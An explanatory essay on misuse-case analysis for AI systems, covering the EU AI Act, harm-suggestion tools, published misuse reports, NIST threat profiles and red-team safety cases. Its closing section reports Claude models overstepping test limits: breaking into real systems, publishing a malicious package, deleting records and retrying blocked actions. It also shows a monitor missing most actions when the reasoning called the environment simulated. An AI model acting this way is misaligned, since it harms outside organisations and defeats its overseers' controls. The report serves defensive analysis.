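The European Union's AI Act uses a related concept, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which does not require a mis-actor. Article 3 defines it as use outside a system's intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The intended purpose is the use that the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to evaluate the risks that may emerge from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse.

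Misuse therefore does not require hostile intent. A human resources department might run job applicants' social media posts through a tool sold for moderating online comments. The department means no harm, but the tool could wrongly mark applicants as toxic and keep them from being hired. Barrett and colleagues' definition also covers this case because it includes unintentional misuse, but an analyst who begins by listing hostile actors could miss it. A hostile act can also be reasonably foreseeable, as the former partner's is.

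The legal term differs most in that it depends on an intended purpose. Sindre and Opdahl ask whether a sequence of actions causes loss, but a lawyer first has to ask what the provider said the system was for. If the provider had recommended the moderation tool for screening applicants in its brochure, that use would be intended and so would not be misuse. Article 9 would still require the provider to assess the risks, but as risks of intended use. The legal term is also awkward to apply to models without a fixed set of uses.

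The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to sensitive uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The retailer's assistant would normally fall into neither group, so Article 9 would not require its owner to consider misuse by the former partner. Where Article 9 does apply, a provider can use misuse cases to show how it looked for possible misuse. Barrett and colleagues noted that the draft Act did not give detailed instructions for doing so.

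### Tools that suggest uses and harms

Two research tools use language models for similar work, though neither produces misuse cases in Sindre and Opdahl's sense. One of them, *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024), is for people who make AI applications by writing prompts. It shows news reports of past AI incidents that resemble the prompt, and suggests intended uses, high-stakes uses and misuses. In the full version, the user can expand each use into a tree of the people affected and the harms to them. The example of the human resources department with the moderation tool is based on one of Farsight's suggestions.

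Wang and colleagues tested Farsight with 42 Google employees in three groups of 14. Each person spent up to ten minutes listing harms from an email summariser, then used an assigned aid on a toxicity classifier, and finally listed harms from an article summariser unaided. Those who had used Farsight named 2.42 more harms on the final task than on the first, and those who had used a lighter version named 3.00 more. The third group, which had used existing written guides, named 0.14 fewer.

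The average likelihood and severity of the harms did not change significantly in any group, but the ratings were too inconsistent to support a firm conclusion. Seven raters, four of whom also wrote the paper, scored 989 harms without knowing which aid had produced them, and their agreement was only slight. For one harm, damage to a journalist's reputation from a wrong summary, three raters scored the likelihood as 1, 3 and 4 on a four-point scale. Participants did the final task straight after the training, so the study can't show whether the effect lasts.

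Farsight's suggestions begin with a use, which helps to avoid orphans (threats linked to no use), but a link to a use doesn't make a threat plausible. For a maths tutor, Farsight suggested that scammers might use it to explain complex investment schemes to their victims. Some participants found this relevant and others thought it unrealistic. Several also complained that the tool listed harms without suggesting what to do about them. A misuse case at least has a place for mitigations. One participant said that "People have an empathy quota", and worried that warnings like Farsight's could displace more useful work.

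In *ExploreGen*, Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to generate 138 uses of facial recognition and label each by its risk under the AI Act. Every entry gives the domain, the purpose, the capability, who operates the system and who is subject to it, but has no field for someone who abuses it. Twelve developers and thirteen compliance experts evaluated the results. By majority vote, the experts judged 94.5% of the risk labels correct. However, they saw each label and its justification before voting and agreed only moderately with one another, so some may have accepted the model's answer.

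The list covered 72 of the 75 uses that Herdel and colleagues had found in published research, although they counted loose matches. One of the three it missed was smart glasses that display strangers' names and social media activity, which a stalker could use. Herdel and colleagues consider complete coverage practically unattainable. The compliance experts found the tool more directly useful than the developers did, partly because someone else usually chooses the use that developers work on.

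*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviewed 161 papers and counted Farsight among 19 that proposed aids for particular applications, domains or stages of development. It found that research on aids for specific applications and domains remains limited. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) questions who takes part in evaluations of such tools, since developers who already care about responsible AI are more likely to volunteer. Farsight's participants were volunteers. They rated their experience of responsible AI at only 2.55 out of 5 on average, but that rating doesn't measure how much they cared about it.

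*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) describes RiskRAG, which combines ExploreGen with the published documentation of other models and a database of AI incidents. *RiskLens* (2026) builds on Farsight by ranking past incidents according to a product's technical, operational and user-facing attributes. This could help with a weakness that Farsight's users noticed. Farsight matches incidents to the wording of a prompt, and for the maths tutor it returned general articles about chatbots making things up. For the retailer's assistant, the relevant incidents would be those involving systems that could read customers' records or pay out money, even if those systems had nothing to do with shopping.

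## Do misuse cases still work when a model has no fixed set of uses?

Sindre and Opdahl's procedure begins with a list of the services that ordinary actors want from a system. The retailer's assistant offered three services, so its team would know when the list was complete. The developer of a general-purpose model can never complete the list, because customers apply the model in fields and build it into systems that the developer hadn't considered. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the U.S. AI Safety Institute within NIST, lists this problem first among seven challenges in managing misuse.

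### Counting the pairs

McDermott and Fox's student laboratory has eight use cases and three abusers. An analyst who checks every abuser against every use has 24 pairs to examine, which takes four hours at ten minutes each. If a model had 1,000 uses and 10 kinds of abuser, to use invented numbers, there would be 10,000 pairs. Examining them at the same pace would take about 1,667 hours, or most of a working year.

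Counting pairs of one use and one abuser also understates the work, because some misuse cases include two uses, like the retailer's gift note with a hidden instruction. Eight uses form 28 pairs, which makes 84 combinations with three abusers. For the invented model, the same calculation gives almost 5 million combinations.

The volume might be manageable if a language model drafts the misuse cases. The bigger problem is that the figure of 1,000 was a guess. Customers keep finding new uses for a model, and every tool they connect adds more, so an analyst who has examined 10,000 pairs can't tell what share of the total that is.

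Describing the uses more broadly doesn't help either. At the extreme, a single use case, "Answer a request", covers every use of a general-purpose model. But every misuse then includes that use case, so Torabi Dashti and Radomirović's test for orphans would pass all of them, even "Make a weapon".

### What developers expected and what they found

OpenAI opened its GPT-3 language model to outside developers in June 2020. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) compares the misuse OpenAI had expected with the misuse it later found. The company's rules and detection systems at first focused on risks such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, its programming model. OpenAI later stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

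OpenAI had failed to anticipate some of this misuse and had underestimated how common the rest would be. Misuse cases could help with the first mistake, since an analyst who puts a spammer next to the use case "Write an advertisement" will think of medical spam fairly quickly. Misuse cases help much less with the second, because the template has no method for estimating how many spammers there will be.

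A team can also anticipate the right misuse but get the steps wrong. OpenAI knew of influence operations in which people wrote long misleading articles by hand, so it limited the length of GPT-3's output. In a pilot study, the limits had little effect on policy violations. OpenAI came to believe that short posts amplifying misleading content could be the greater risk. In Sindre and Opdahl's terms, OpenAI had the wrong basic path and had attached its mitigation to that path.

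Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs to copy its abilities). Both of OpenAI's early worries are on this list. In most of the cyber operations, AI carried out or coordinated parts of the attack instead of just answering questions. The worry about malware now seems to have been correct but early, and a team that had dropped malware in 2022 for lack of cases would have had to add it back. However, Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, so we can't tell from them whether spam and abusive role-play are still more common.

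The 2026 cases also make the abuser's profile harder to write. Anthropic found that the sophistication of an attack is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it. A hacktivist with stolen access keys, several criminals and a state espionage operator each kept up campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. A model can now supply much of the skill that separates McDermott and Fox's Script Kiddie from their Nazgul. A useful profile has to describe what the abuser can do with the model and any other available AI tools, and the analyst can't know that without testing.

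### Writing misuse cases for each product

Analysts can get a finite list back by writing misuse cases for each product rather than for the model itself. OpenAI did something similar in GPT-3's first years, when it reviewed customers' use cases and tested new kinds of use with a few customers. The people who build a product also control some of its most dependable defences, such as the refund limit in the retailer's payment software.

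This works only where a product has an owner who wants to prevent misuse. In some of Anthropic's cases, the attacker built the product. One espionage operator, whom Anthropic links to Russia, set up automated workflows that rebuilt the operator's malware whenever security software detected it. Nobody was going to write misuse cases for that system. A general chat assistant has an owner, but it has roughly as many uses as the model underneath, so a list of its misuse cases is no easier to finish than a list for the model.

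### Starting from severe harms

The alternative is to choose a harm that would be serious whatever the model's purpose, then work back to who might cause it and what help they would need. Sindre and Opdahl's 2005 procedure starts from the owner's assets, whereas the AI Safety Institute's draft starts from public safety and national security.

Under the draft, a developer first forecasts what a planned model will be able to do, using evidence from similar models already in use. Before training begins, it writes a list of threat profiles. These resemble misuse cases closely, although the draft uses its own term for them:

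| Misuse case or abuse case | Threat profile |
|---|---|
| Misuser profile, or the abuser's resources, skills and objectives | The actor or actors who may misuse the model |
| Basic path | The chain of tasks needed to cause the harm |
| Use case included | How relevant the model's capabilities are to each task |
| Worst case threat | The harm that the model could help the actor cause |

One capability can require several profiles. In the draft's example, a criminal organisation and a nation state might make different use of a model that finds software vulnerabilities automatically. McDermott and Fox split an abuse case between the Script Kiddie and the Nazgul for much the same reason. The developer then estimates the likelihood and impact of each harm from the actors' motives, capacity and number, counting only the risk the model adds beyond what those actors could already do with existing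 tools.

The guideline never got past the draft stage. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the second draft, invited comments until March 15, 2025. A list of current drafts from NIST (2026), dated March 2, still included it, and NIST had announced no final version on its updates page by early December 2026. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, the part of NIST that issued the draft, has changed its name twice since then and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

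The European Union has a similar requirement in its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories with the most advanced models must write scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, and four risks are always included: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. The code requires only an appropriate number of scenarios at an appropriate level of detail, so they may be less specific than misuse cases.

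Many such scenarios are orphans by Torabi Dashti and Radomirović's test. "A terrorist group makes a biological weapon with the model's help" includes no particular use case, and a developer could copy it unchanged from one model's file to the next. But a use case is required in order to tie the threat to something about this system that an analyst can check, and a measured capability can also do that. If tests show that the model gives this group no more help with any step than a textbook would, the scenario doesn't apply to this model. A team could therefore ask which step the model changes in each scenario and by how much, and treat the scenario as an orphan if there is no answer.

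A capability is still a worse basis for a misuse case than a use case is. Designers choose a use case and can drop it, but they discover many of a model's capabilities only after training and may find them hard to remove. Removing a model's ability to find vulnerabilities would also make it less useful to the people who fix them. The AI Safety Institute warns that an inexpensive test may suggest a dangerous capability that a more realistic one doesn't confirm, and that success at one task may reveal little about a related task.

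Methods for measuring this help are still under development. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) requests comments by February 22, 2027 on a new draft. "Uplift" is the extra ability someone gains from a model, and SI stands for "super intelligence". The results affect what developers release. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey from the research organisation GovAI, describes how evaluations before release inform the release conditions and the design of safeguards.

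Starting from severe harms also leaves out many other harms. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) objected that the AI Safety Institute's draft doesn't help developers prevent improper bias or unlawful discrimination. The draft does include some harms to individuals, such as nonconsensual sexual images. But a list that begins with threats to public safety is unlikely to include a former partner who asks a shop's assistant for an address, even though he may kill someone.

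### Refuting a scenario

Once a developer has a scenario with a named actor, it can try to refute the scenario as McDermott and Fox suggested, by having people with similar means attempt the abuse. The AI Safety Institute's draft recommends nearly the same test. The developer compares its red team's expertise, resources and time with the actor's, and makes the team's task easier if the team has less. The team also looks for the minimum level of access at which it can succeed, which corresponds to the minimum privilege in an abuse case.

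*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a complete safety case for a hypothetical developer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. Here, a red team attacks the safeguards so that the developer can estimate how much effort it takes to evade them. The developer puts that estimate into a mathematical model of how much the extra effort would discourage misuse, and uses the result to judge whether the remaining risk is low.

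Suppose the fastest member of a red team needed 60 hours to get one useful answer past a model's safeguards (another invented figure). This is fairly good evidence that the Script Kiddie, who gives up after about 24 hours, would fail, but not that the Nazgul, who has 90 days, would. A safety case goes further than a refutation because it also estimates how many people of each kind might try and how much harm they would do. Those estimates are harder to test than the time it takes to get past the safeguards.

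Refutations go out of date, so the developer that Clymer and colleagues describe keeps updating its estimate after release, which gives it a chance to respond when evasion becomes easier. A red team hired to imitate an amateur in 2025 may also be too weak to represent one in 2026, because amateurs now have better AI tools.

### Learning from observed misuse

A developer can also add the misuse it observes to its list. OpenAI changed its detection systems in response to real cases, and Anthropic used what it learned from each operation to strengthen its safeguards. Other companies can use published cases as the library of reusable misuse cases that Sindre and Opdahl recommended. In its draft, the AI Safety Institute tells developers assessing severe harms to study the misuse of similar models and to plan how they will add new threat profiles.

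Developers can learn only from misuse they notice. In one of Anthropic's cases, an attacker used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so the activity would have appeared under an honest customer's account. A developer sees even less when people download a model and run it on their own machines. Somebody also has to suffer the misuse before developers can learn from it. That may be tolerable for medical spam, which a company can block after the first complaints, but not for a biological weapon.

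### Harm without a misuser

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems without anyone intending it. All four happened during cybersecurity tests in which a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. The instructions didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise, and they stated that the model had no internet access, although a configuration error had left the connection open.

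In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security vendor's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and deleted some of its records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic's first account, published in July, treated the incidents it covered as closer to operational failures. The September assessment also faults the models for recklessness and for reasoning that dismissed evidence that the systems were real. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight.

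US agencies now call such events control incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's policies or controls. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. The retailer's gift note falls outside this definition because a dishonest customer wrote the instruction. The AI Safety Institute's draft, by contrast, covers deliberate misuse but not accidents. The European code's "loss of control" scenarios can include harm that nobody intended.

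An analyst could still fit the incidents into a misuse case by treating the model as the mis-actor, as Alexander treated the weather. The use case would be "Run a security exercise" and the misuse case "Break into a system outside the exercise". One precondition is that the test machine can reach the internet. Writing that down would have given the analyst a reason to check the connection instead of relying on the sentence in the instructions. The obvious mitigations are to state the limits of the task, grant only the access it requires, and restrict the network to approved addresses. These are among the measures that NIST, NSA and CISA recommend. Both the precondition and the mitigations are much easier to identify in hindsight.

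Treating the model as an opponent is more useful than treating ice as one, because a model can respond to countermeasures. Anthropic tested how a classifier that blocks dangerous actions in its coding product would have handled the incidents. In a limited number of reruns, Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying a similar action another way, though the classifier usually blocked that too. Another monitor, which reviews activity afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when its input included the model's written reasoning, which described the environment as simulated. It flagged about half when that reasoning was removed. A second round of misuse cases, aimed at the defences, could prompt a team to look for such weaknesses.

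The misuser profile can mislead an analyst because a mis-actor's name implies a motive. "Rogue model" implies the wrong one here, and an analyst who used that name would look for secret plans. The evidence supports describing the mis-actor as a single copy of the model, working for 10 to 34 hours on the task it was given, with whatever access someone had left open. The person who misconfigured the test also qualifies as an inadvertent misuser. Including that person in the diagram leads to checks on the network, while including the model leads to monitoring and changes in training. Anthropic argues for both kinds of defence.

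Neither drawing shows how likely a model is to behave this way. Measuring that takes repeated tests. When Anthropic recreated the exercise in simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The company advises caution about these rates, partly because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and partly because models that concluded they were in a simulation were right. None of its earlier tests had included both mixed signals about whether the exercise was real and a task with no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added that combination but thinks other gaps probably remain.
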